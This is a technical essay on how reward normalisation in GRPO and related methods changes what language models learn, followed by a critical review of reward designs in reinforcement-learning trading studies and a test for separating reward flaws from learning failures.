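| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Update size with division | Update size without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
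| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The update sizes follow from an identity for rewards of 0 and 1, which Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The right answers make up a share μ of the group and each has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ, so together they contribute μ(1 − μ)/σ, which equals σ because σ² = μ(1 − μ). The wrong answers contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. The update therefore moves the model from wrong answers towards right ones with a strength of σ, or σ² if the advantages are not divided by σ.

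### What the division maximises

Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. In a very large group, the mean is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the expected update is ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With it, the expected update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over all prompts instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues and add the exact calculation for small groups.

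GRPO weights a small improvement in a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so the same small improvement counts more than twice as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on a medium one. Raising one prompt from 90% to 100% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 80%.

If the model could solve every prompt perfectly, both objectives would have the same optimum. When improving on one prompt makes the model worse at another, the optima can differ. Suppose one policy always solves an easy prompt and solves a medium one half the time, while another solves them 90% and 75% of the time. The second has the higher average success rate, 82.5% compared with 75%. But its values of 2 arcsin √p add up to 4.59, compared with 4.71 for the first, so the first scores higher under GRPO with large groups.

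The effect is weaker in the small groups that developers use. With eight answers per prompt, the weight is about 2.5 at a success rate of 5% and 1.9 at 50%. At the 5% rate, a group of eight usually contains no right answer and so contributes nothing to the update. Coming within 5% of the large-group update takes 11 answers per prompt at a success rate of 50% and 69 at a success rate of 5%.

Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an eight-billion-parameter model. In the large-group limit, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

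In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Larger updates may explain part of this gap, since σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so improving performance on one prompt never made it worse on another.

### Groups with no variation in reward

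A group teaches the model nothing if all its answers are wrong, as with the unsolved programming puzzles, or if all are right. The probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight answers, the chance that all receive the same reward is below 1% when the model's success rate is 50%, and 66% when it is 5% or 95%. Over the whole collection of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have no variation in reward, as would 17% of groups of 64. On about 11% of the problems, the model had succeeded in all 64 attempts or in none, and larger groups would hardly help with those.

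The wording of a prompt can decide whether training works at all. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the model got 0.08% of answers right. At that rate, more than 99% of groups would have had no variation in reward, leaving only about 40 useful groups in a run of 6,400. With three worked examples, the success rate rose to 18.3%, which is enough for about 80% of groups to be useful.

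Other parts of the objective still affect the model when the rewards don't vary. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a model on problems it could not solve. Only a penalty for moving away from the reference model still influenced training, and the length of the shortest answers fell sharply. On easy problems, learning broke down once the model got every answer right.

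A method called DAPO discards groups of answers that all received the same reward and samples new ones. It learned fastest in the simulation by Bay and Yearick, but it had to generate 3.5 times as many answers.

When every attempt fails, penalties alone determine the update, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny penalty into a large negative advantage. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and one also incurs a penalty of 0.01 for being too long. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as for a single wrong answer among seven right ones.

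### Overconfident forecasts

When answers are definitely right or wrong, the division only changes how much priority each prompt gets, but when outcomes are random, it can change which answer is best for a single prompt.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no events. If a model gives an event probability q, its reward is ln q when the event happens and ln(1 − q) when it doesn't. The average reward is highest when q is the true probability.

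Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half of the answers in a group are 70% while the other half are 90%. All the answers are scored against the same outcome.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 90% minus reward for saying 70% | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

A forecast of 90% earns less reward on average because its penalty is large when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves which forecast scored higher but not by how much, so GRPO makes the overconfident forecast more likely.

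The distortion depends on the current policy. Bereket and Leskovec calculate that it is negligible while the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 1% and 99%. As the forecasts gather on one side of 50%, the rewards vary more when the unlikely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for being wrong. This makes the model more confident, which increases the distortion.

In an experiment with 20 kinds of question, GRPO converged to the lowest available forecast, 1%, whenever the true probability was below 50%, and to the highest, 99%, whenever it was above. The average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies was 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the gap was 0.002.

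The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter language model to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy on the yes-or-no predictions was almost the same, 67% and 68%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the poor calibration. PPO, which used a critic and no group normalisation, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

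### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Subtracting the group mean is harmless as long as each answer's reward depends only on that answer. But some designers also reward variety, so that the model doesn't always give the same answer, and this bonus depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose a group has two answers, and each earns a bonus of 1 if they differ. Both get the bonus or neither does, so subtracting the mean cancels it and it has no effect on training.

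In larger groups, part of the bonus survives. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that a bonus of this kind keeps a fraction

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of its proper weight in groups of K answers, which is one third for K = 4 and always less than half. An answer that differs from the rest also raises the rewards of the others. GRPO counts this against it, because each answer has to beat the group's average.

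To test the theory, Gao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for choices that differed from the rest of the group. Under the reward as written, the best policy picks the top option about 54% of the time.

| How often the model picks the top option | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy under the reward as written | 54% | 54% |
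| Predicted, subtracting the mean only | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| Predicted, subtracting the mean and dividing | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Trained model, subtracting the mean and dividing | 69.5% | 71.7% |

The trained models settled within one percentage point of the predictions, so too little training does not explain why they fell short of 54%. Most of the shift comes from subtracting the mean. The division happens to undo part of that shift here, but makes almost no difference in groups of six.

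In a more realistic test, the model answered survey questions as if it were a random adult from a given country, with a reward for matching the real spread of opinions. Before training, the squared error was 0.20. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, or 0.51 with the division, because the model nearly always gave the majority answer.

Gao and colleagues propose crediting each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. This reduced the error to 0.08. If the bonus is the same for both members of every pair, multiplying its weight by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the group size, also works. The multiplier is 3 for groups of four, but no multiplier helps with groups of two.

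### Several rewards at once

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Applying GRPO to the sum discards information. For example, if one answer in a group of two earns nothing, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other earns one of the two possible points or both.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately within the group and only then add the results:

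$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{R_{1,i}-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + w_2\,\frac{R_{2,i}-\mu_2}{\sigma_2} + \dots$$

The weights w reflect the designer's priorities. In the example, an answer that earns both points now gets +2 and one that earns a single point gets +1. Finally, the method standardises these sums across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The researchers tested the method by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1. The figures are averages over five runs.

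| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without dividing by σ, the model learned to call tools but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but a more specific reason may be the ranges of the rewards. Rewards differ by 1 when answers to a question differ only in format, but by as much as 6 when they differ in correctness. Dividing by σ puts the advantages in both kinds of group on the same scale. Without it, the format has little influence on training, so a larger weight on the format reward might have worked as well.

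GDPO also removes any priority that the designer set through the reward ranges. A designer who gave correctness a range six times as wide because it mattered more has to use the weights instead. Even then, the weights may have little effect if one goal is much easier than the other. In a test on mathematics problems, the second reward was for staying within a length limit. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often a model with seven billion parameters exceeded the limit.

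Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on a hard mathematics competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers exceeded the limit.

### Whether to divide

The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is that this changes what the model maximises. Dr. GRPO omits the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, and the forecasting experiments show that it can ruin a model's probabilities. Qi and colleagues add that normalising small advantages amplifies noise, but their experiments test normalisation across a batch, not division within a group.

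The main reason to divide is stability. Dividing keeps updates at a similar size when reward ranges differ, and the tool-calling runs show what can happen without it. Liu and colleagues also found that training occasionally failed when they removed the final batch normalisation from GDPO, which conflicts with Qi and colleagues' advice. The two studies used different methods and rewards, so neither result necessarily applies to the other's setting. Dividing also gives hard prompts extra weight, which some designers may want.

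For a single right-or-wrong reward, the choice may not matter much. Hou compared variants of GRPO over 80 training steps, with two runs each. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for a standard run. That lead is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same variant. The test was short, and Dr. GRPO also changes how the algorithm treats long answers, so a small effect of the division could easily have gone unnoticed.

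Hou also reversed the checker's verdict at random in 10% of cases during training, and the model still achieved 91% of the usual improvement in one run and 106% in the other. According to Hou, this is because the errors turn an expected reward of R into 0.8R + 0.1, and GRPO removes such changes in scale and offset.

This is only partly right. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, but each reward is still 0 or 1, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink along with the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 20%, the errors reduce the expected gap in advantage from 2.5 to 1.8. That is a slightly larger reduction than the 20% they would cause without dividing by the standard deviation. The optimiser, which rescales the updates again, is a more likely reason the model learned so well.

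### Choosing a method and reading the logs

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The size of returns is unknown or grows during training | Divide rewards by a running standard deviation of returns, and subtract nothing |
| An agent with a critic is close to its best performance | Use unnormalised advantages |
| One right-or-wrong reward with definite answers | Subtract the group mean, and test whether the division helps |
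| Forecasts and other rewards with random outcomes | Subtract the group mean and don't divide |
| Several rewards with different ranges | Normalise each one separately, then set the weights |
| A reward for variety or for matching a distribution | Credit each answer with its effect on the whole group |
| Most groups have no variation in reward | Change the prompts or their difficulty before enlarging the groups |

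Normalised quantities look much the same in good and bad runs, so the logs should also include the raw rewards, with a separate curve for each. In the tool-calling runs without the division, the correctness curve looked fine, but the format curve never rose.

If the raw reward on held-out prompts falls, the algorithm may be maximising something else. In the gene experiment, the raw reward began to fall early in training under GRPO. To check whether the division is the cause, the designer can take a policy that trained well without it and continue training with it. If the raw reward then falls steadily in repeated runs, the division is probably moving the policy away from the optimum. For forecasts, a histogram of the predicted probabilities also reveals the problem, because they cluster near 0 and 1.

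Groups without variation need to be counted separately as all right or all wrong. The number of all-right groups normally grows as the model learns. If most groups are all wrong from the start, the model has almost nothing to learn from.

A designer who normalises advantages within each batch can plot the standard deviation of the raw advantages next to the largest normalised advantage. If the standard deviation shrinks while the largest normalised advantage grows, the updates increasingly consist of noise.

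A designer who rewards variety should track how much the answers differ. When Gao and colleagues raised the weight of such a reward from 0.25 to 2 under GRPO with groups of two, the average distance between answers fell from 0.193 to 0.147. If a larger weight makes the answers more alike, the designer should change how the algorithm assigns credit instead of raising the weight further.

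## Trading agents trained on different rewards: what the experiments show

Many studies train trading agents with different reward formulas and compare the results. Differences in the results can come from the formulas, but also from luck, the learning algorithm, or plotting the rewards instead of the money earned. A small experiment in He's (2026) *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart.

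### Trading on a random walk

The agents used Q-learning with a table of estimates, and could buy, sell or hold a single asset. Its price started at 100 and changed each day for 200 days by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent observed only which of 5 to 20 price bands the current price was in. The standard agent had a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, acted at random 10% of the time and started with all estimates at 0.

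In one comparison, results were stable and close to zero when the reward was gains divided by the initial balance, but fluctuated and were consistently negative when the reward included a volatility penalty. The researcher concludes that the form of the reward strongly influences learning.

However, these agents could not have learned a profitable skill from any reward. The expected price change is zero regardless of past prices, so the expected profit from holding any number of shares overnight is also zero. Trading costs would make it negative. He acknowledges that no strategy should consistently make money in this market, but still treats the differences between rewards as informative.

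The results also depend heavily on luck. Holding one share for all 200 days gives a profit with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. Because He generated the prices with a single fixed random seed, the agents apparently all traded the same price path. If the price happened to fall, every agent that tended to hold shares lost money, so similar results from several agents are weak evidence.

On that one path, an agent could even have made money without any skill, because the price bands ran from the lowest to the highest price of the whole series. If prices ranged from 90 to 110, the lowest of five bands would indicate that the price was within 5 of its minimum for the entire period, which no real trader could know at the time.

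Another problem is that the agent did not observe how many shares it held, although its reward depended on this. If the price drops by 1, an agent with ten shares loses 10, while an agent with no shares loses nothing, so the same action in the same price band could have very different rewards.

Dividing every reward by the initial balance should not change this agent's behaviour, as with any Q-learner whose table of estimates starts at 0. If the plots show sums of rewards, a loss of 50 from a balance of 10,000 appears as −0.005, which would explain a curve that looks stable and close to zero. The division could affect the agent's actions in He's separate experiments on overconfidence, because there the agent explored less after high rewards.

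A penalty can also lower an agent's total reward without making its trading worse. Suppose an agent holds one share and loses 0.1 times the standard deviation of the daily price change from its reward each day. Over 200 days, the penalties add up to 20 standard deviations, which is more than the typical profit or loss from luck. If the penalty is based on the variability of the agent's own gains, the best policy is to hold nothing, which gives a total of 0. Consistently negative totals would then mean that the agents hadn't learned to stay out of the market or were still making exploratory trades.

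| Point | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The price had no drift, and one seed generated it | The paper states it |
| The standard agent started with estimates of 0 and a fixed rate of random actions | The paper states it |
| No reward could produce real trading skill | It follows from the random walk |
| The plots show sums of rewards, not money | Unclear, because the paper uses the same symbol for rewards and for financial gains |
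| The volatility penalty reduced the plotted totals directly | Inference, because the paper gives no formula for the penalty |
| Trading costs caused the losses | No evidence, because the paper mentions no costs |

The contrast most likely arises because one curve used a smaller unit and the other included a penalty. Plotting the account value of both agents in dollars would test this.

### Loss aversion and starting with shares

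He also tested a reward that imitates loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. It multiplies every loss by λ and leaves gains unchanged. Setting λ to 1.5 or 2 brought no consistent improvement over the ordinary reward, and with 2.5 and 3 the totals declined faster.

Arithmetic gives the same pattern if the plots include the multiplied losses. For a daily price change with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the average reward for holding one share is −0.4 × (λ − 1). Over 200 days, this adds up to −80 for λ = 2 and −160 for λ = 3, even though the expected profit is zero.

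Loss aversion can also keep an agent out of good investments. If daily gains follow a bell curve and λ is 2, holding an asset is worthwhile only if its average daily gain is at least 28% of its daily standard deviation. That is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.4, far above that of most investments. In the earlier one-asset example, where the daily gain averages 0.05% with a standard deviation of 1%, the agent should stay out for any λ above about 1.13.

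The threshold depends on how often the agent receives a reward. Over longer periods, the average gain grows faster than the standard deviation, so fewer periods end in a loss. If the designer calculated the reward every 31 trading days instead of every day, an agent with λ = 2 would do best to hold the same asset. A designer who copies λ = 2 from research on human psychology also has to choose the period over which losses are measured.

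In another experiment, agents that started with 5 or 10 shares did much better than agents that started with none. The paper suggests that the shares helped them learn by giving immediate feedback. Another explanation is that the agents still held shares when the price rose. Keeping ten shares for 200 days gives a profit with a standard deviation of about 141, so one favourable price path could easily produce the whole effect. Comparing the agents with a trader who kept the starting shares would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that baseline.

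### Separate reward components in currency trading

Real markets may contain patterns that an agent can learn. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) trained agents on hourly euro-dollar exchange rates from 2022 to 2024. The simulation included commissions, overnight interest, the gap between buying and selling prices, and orders filled at worse prices than expected. Agents could borrow up to 30 times their own capital.

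The reward had eleven components, including profit after costs and penalties for volatility, drops from the account's peak value, frequent trading and forced liquidation. Saidd recorded each component separately and tested seven versions of the reward, from profit alone to the full formula.

| Version | Total gain | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit alone) | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 8.6% |
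| 3 | 41.2% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 43.2% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| 7 (all components) | 57.1% | 2.3% |

Every reward with added components led to smaller falls than profit alone, but the gains went up and down from version to version. Saidd attributes this variation to interactions between the components. Each version was trained only once, so chance is an equally plausible explanation. With the full reward, switching from double DQN to ordinary DQN reduced the gain from 57% to 25%, slightly more than the difference in gain between the full reward and profit alone. In a separate experiment on ways of adding to a position, one run gained only 13%, although it appears to have allowed the same actions as the 57% run.

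Saidd also measured all these gains on the training data. They show how well each agent fitted prices it had already seen, and Saidd makes no claim about new prices. On the same data, buying and holding lost 1.1% and random trading lost 34.6%, mostly because random trading made more trades and so had higher trading costs.

The paper's Sharpe ratios seem to be calculated differently for agents and baselines, so even this shared measure needs checking. The best agent gained 14.8% a year with a volatility of 4.1%, which implies a ratio of about 3.6, but the paper reports 0.77. For buying and holding, the same calculation gives the reported figure of −0.36.

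### Five kinds of reward on the same exchange rate

In *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, Bertašius (2025) compared rewards on 15-minute prices for the same two currencies. Each agent was a deep Q-network with the same settings, and each reward had five training runs. For each kind of reward, the table shows the version the thesis analysed, with results per 10,000 of starting capital.

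| Reward | Mean gain (standard deviation across runs) | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in account value | 9.3% (1.5) | 1.14 | 765 | 186 |
| Average gain adjusted for downside risk | 2.2% (0.4) | 0.30 | 1,001 | 273 |
| Profit minus penalties for risk, costs and falls | 6.6% (1.1) | 0.96 | 396 | 959 |
| Larger of a learned score and an expert's score | 6.3% (2.0) | 0.77 | 862 | 353 |
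| Profit minus the profit of an all-knowing expert | −3.1% (1.2) | −0.34 | 1,151 | 53 |

The agent trained on the risk-adjusted reward had a lower Sharpe ratio and a larger fall than the one trained on profit, so the risk-adjusted reward did not make trading safer. Similarly, dividing by volatility failed to make most of the gas-trading agents cautious. Explicit penalties worked better, halving the largest fall while reducing the gain by 2.7 percentage points.

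The result for the last reward probably reflects a learning problem. If the expert's profit doesn't depend on the agent's actions, subtracting it lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy is the same as under plain profit. But the average reward per step was about −0.000003, compared with 0.037 for the reward based on account value. All agents used the same step size and exploration settings, so the difference in scale alone could have slowed learning. In the thesis, agents trained on rewards in percentages or logarithms also learned less smoothly than those trained on rewards in money. Over 15 minutes, these three formulas measure nearly the same thing, but in very different units.

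The gains are also likely overstated, because Bertašius saved a model after each of 50 training episodes and picked the one that did best on the test period. If 50 unrelated models had no skill and their gains had a standard deviation of 5%, the best would still gain about 11% on average. Models from one training run resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it favours rewards whose results fluctuate most. Bertašius also describes a simulation with commissions and a gap between buying and selling prices, but later says transaction costs were left out.

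### Market makers that stop trading

A market maker continually offers to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. It can profit even without predicting prices if enough people accept its offers.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) trained one agent on profit alone and another on profit with penalties for holding too many shares or too little cash. Both agents used an actor–critic method, and training lasted 400 episodes of up to 200 steps. The simulated share price followed a random process, and buyers and sellers made offers scattered around the previous price.

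The researchers judged both agents by realised profit, without the penalties. The agent trained on profit alone made exactly 0 profit for long stretches, probably because it set prices that nobody would accept. The agent with penalties ended its early episodes sooner but went on to earn much more. It also typically had a narrower spread, which attracts more trades.

If this result holds up, the first agent failed to learn the best policy for its own reward, since another policy earned more profit in the same market. One possible reason is that an agent that never trades always earns 0, so it learns little about how to change its prices. An agent with too many shares still incurs the penalty, which gives it a reason to sell some. Nand and Guney don't report how many times they repeated the training or mention any trading costs. Realised profit also ignores losses on unsold shares, so it can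 make a market maker with a large inventory look better than it is.

Agents trained on profit alone don't always become inactive. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four rewards while keeping the observations, actions and network the same. Agents trained on plain profit managed their inventory poorly, and their holdings varied widely. A penalty on the whole inventory controlled it well but reduced profits.

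### Rewards that create different types of traders

Aldridge and colleagues, whose cryptocurrency agents came up earlier, used rewards to create three types of traders. All three started from the same gain divided by volatility. The "rational" agent had extra penalties for volatility and trading, and the "manipulator" received a bonus for trading and a low discount factor. The "herd-follower" received a bonus for following recent price movements:

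$$\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(\text{recent price change})\,(f-0.5)$$

Here f is the invested share of the account, which could be 0, 0.5 or 1, and κ is the weight of the bonus. After a price rise, the bonus is κ/2 for full investment and −κ/2 for holding nothing.

The agents traded three cryptocurrencies, using hourly prices from March 2024 to February 2026. The researchers compared how often each strategy lost more than 2% in an hour. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest runs of such losses, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. In an analysis of the networks' inputs, recent price movements influenced the herd-follower most, which is what its reward was designed to produce.

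The inactivity of the rational agents trained with a policy gradient method on AAVE and SUI is harder to interpret. The same reward and method produced an agent that kept trading Ethereum Classic. Over the whole period, Ethereum Classic lost three quarters of its value, while AAVE rose by 9%. The agents couldn't bet on falling prices, so if inactivity had been a sensible response to the market, it would have been most likely on Ethereum Classic. A deep Q-network trained on the same reward did trade AAVE. This suggests that the learning method contributed to the inactivity, although one run per setting can't establish that.

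In a theoretical follow-up, Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, calculates when the bonus makes a herd-follower ignore profit. For an agent that considers only the next reward and is half invested, following the trend is always best if

$$\kappa > \frac{|\mu|+k}{s+\delta}+\lambda_{\text{crash}}$$

where μ is the expected price change, k the trading cost, s the recent volatility, δ a small constant and λ_crash the weight of a penalty for holding assets during a crash. With an expected fall of 0.05%, a cost of 0.1% and a volatility of 1%, the first term is about 0.15. Any bonus weight more than 0.15 above the crash penalty then makes the agent buy after a rise, even though it expects to lose money.

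The same paper shows that testing traders one at a time can be misleading. When tested alone, a herd-follower has losing streaks of at most two periods, because it sells half of the account's value after each fall. But when many herd-followers share a market, those sales push the price down further. In one example with normally distributed news, price declines last 6.3 periods on average in a market dominated by herd-followers, and 1.2 periods when the same number of traders bet against the last price movement. Volatility is the same in both markets.

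The best policy for a profit-seeking agent also depends on what the other agents do. In Aldridge's model, betting against the herd always loses money, and following it becomes more profitable as more agents do so. When 15% of the profit-seeking agents followed the herd at the start of a simulation, the share fell to 1%, but when 40% did, it rose to 98%. The reward and the fee were the same in both simulations, so the difference in the final policies came only from the starting share.

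### Stock indices, options and other comparisons

Kashif and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diversified Portfolio Management Across Global Equity Markets*, tested five designs on shares from the Nasdaq-100, Nikkei 225 and Euro Stoxx 50. Some rewards measured absolute performance, others measured performance relative to a benchmark, and all included trading costs. Each of the 16 tests used five years of data for training, one for validation and one for testing. No design significantly beat buying and holding across all three markets, although some did well on the Euro Stoxx 50.

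If the agent can't influence the index and every episode has the same length, subtracting the index's gain from each reward works much like subtracting a baseline. It can reduce noise but doesn't change which policy is best, so any difference in results would come from the learning process.

Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, trained agents to decide when to close a position in stock-index options. The position earns money if the index stays calm and can lose heavily if it moves sharply. Training used data from 2016 to 2023, and the test covered 2024 to 2026 with realistic prices and commissions. An actor–critic agent that started from random weights gained 0.18% on average over seven runs. An agent that first learned from examples of well-timed exits gained 37.54%. Training on the examples alone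 produced a gain of 35.57%, so reinforcement learning added little. The researchers also tried four versions of the reward, with five runs each, and the results on new data were similar.

Small changes to a reward can matter more in other set-ups. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) trains an agent to use tools and trade shares, with a decision threshold of 1.5% that helps determine when to buy, sell or hold. Raising or lowering the threshold by half a percentage point cut the average annual gain by about 40%. A badly chosen threshold made the agent settle on a single action, such as always buying or always holding.

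Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) trained agents on data from the British FTSE index and changed only the reward. On other indices, agents with profit-based rewards traded more aggressively and had more variable results. Those with risk-aware or infrequent rewards were steadier and had smaller falls in value.

Some studies don't make the comparison that would test their claim. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combine four measures of gain and risk and argue that this works better than a single measure. But they compare their agent with algorithms from a trading platform rather than with the same agent trained on a single measure. They also compare its 36.4% annual gain on Broadcom shares with the historical average of the S&P 500, so the figure doesn't show whether the agent did better than holding Broadcom.

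### What repeats across the studies

Nine of these eleven experiments compare different rewards or reward settings on the same measure. Of the other two, it is unclear what quantity He's plots add up, and Srivastava and colleagues report no results for a competing reward. A shared measure is not enough for a reliable comparison if it comes from training data or a single run.

| Study | Data used to judge the agents | Runs per reward | Trading costs |
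|---|---|---|---|
| He | One random price path | Unclear | None mentioned |
| Saidd | Training data | 1 | Included |
| Nand and Guney | Simulated training episodes | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Aldridge and colleagues | Separate test period | 1 | Included |
| Bertašius | Test period, also used to pick models | 5 | Contradictory |
| Wang and colleagues | Separate test period | 5 | Included |

The most consistent finding is that explicit penalties for risk can reduce large losses. Saidd, Bertašius, and Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar all found this, though the way Saidd and Bertašius evaluated their agents weakens their evidence. The effect of these penalties on profit was much less consistent. They raised it for Nand and Guney, lowered it for Bertašius, and did both for Saidd.

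Inactivity also appeared under different types of reward: profit alone in market making, a volatility penalty in cryptocurrency trading and a poorly chosen threshold in share trading. The learning algorithm and its starting point often mattered as much as the reward, and far more in the options study.

### A minimum design for a fair comparison

1. Choose the evaluation measure before training, and calculate it in the same way for every agent and baseline. Use the account's value after costs, count unsold assets at their market price, and turn off exploratory actions.
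2. Give all agents the same data, costs, borrowing limits and starting wealth. Put the rewards on a similar scale, or tune the learning settings separately for each reward with the same number of attempts.
3. Choose penalty weights and saved models on validation data. Use the test data only once, after making all these choices.
4. Include an agent that never trades and one that buys and holds the same asset. If the trained agent is invested only half the time on average, add a baseline that always keeps half of its money in the asset. A random agent that trades equally often shows how much of a loss comes from costs.
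5. Test on many price paths, and use the same paths for every reward. In He's market, measuring the difference between two agents that each hold about one share to within a standard error of 1 takes about 400 paths per agent if each has its own paths. If they share paths and their profits have a correlation of 0.9, about 40 are enough.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds on each path or period. More seeds reduce the effect of luck in training, but they can't show whether a result depends on one unusual price path.
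7. With real prices, use several assets and test periods. Even a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of data before its average gain is two standard errors above zero.
8. Run the whole procedure on random walks without drift as a check. If an agent makes a consistent profit on new paths there, the simulation probably contains an error or gives the agent information about future prices.

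## Finding out whether the reward or the learning is at fault

When an agent learns to behave badly, the designer can compare its return with that of a policy known to be good, using the same reward for both. If the good policy has the higher return, the learning is at fault because it failed to find a better policy. If the agent's policy has the higher return, the reward ranks bad behaviour above good behaviour, and better training won't help.

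### The reference-policy test

Suppose an agent has learned to hold nothing in the one-asset market from earlier sections, where the asset's daily gain averages 0.05% with a standard deviation of 1%. The designer's reference policy always keeps half of the account in the asset, and its gains over 250 trading days add up to 6.25% on average. The reward is the account's daily gain in percent minus a variance penalty with weight λ, and rewards are not discounted.

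| λ | Gains of the reference policy | Its penalties | Its return | Return of the inactive agent | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 0 | Learning |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 31.25 | −25 | 0 | Reward |

At a weight of 0.5, the best position is 5% of the account, which returns about 0.3 a year. The inactive agent isn't quite optimal, but even perfect training would produce an agent that hardly invests, so the designer has to lower the weight.

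Both policies need the same discount factor, costs and episode length, with exploratory actions turned off. The test also needs enough episodes to estimate returns precisely. The reference policy's yearly gains have a standard deviation of about 8, so estimating its return with a standard error of 1 takes about 60 simulated years.

Even if a reference policy earns more reward than the agent, the reward may still be flawed, because a third policy could earn even more and behave worse than both. The designer should repeat the test after fixing the learning. It also helps to score both policies by the evaluation measure. If the reference policy scores lower than the agent on both the reward and the evaluation measure, it wasn't a good reference.

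### When nobody knows a good policy

The reference policy can be any policy that scores higher than the current agent on the evaluation measure. It can come from a person controlling the agent by hand, an earlier version of the agent, or an agent trained on a different reward. In a market without patterns, such as He's random walk, no such policy exists, and neither the reward nor the learning causes the lack of profit.

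If the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, people can rank recordings of different behaviours, and the designer can check whether the reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a single score, and warns that the score is unreliable if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

Another option is to shrink the problem until value iteration can solve it, or to simplify it until a formula gives the answer.

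### A market with a known answer

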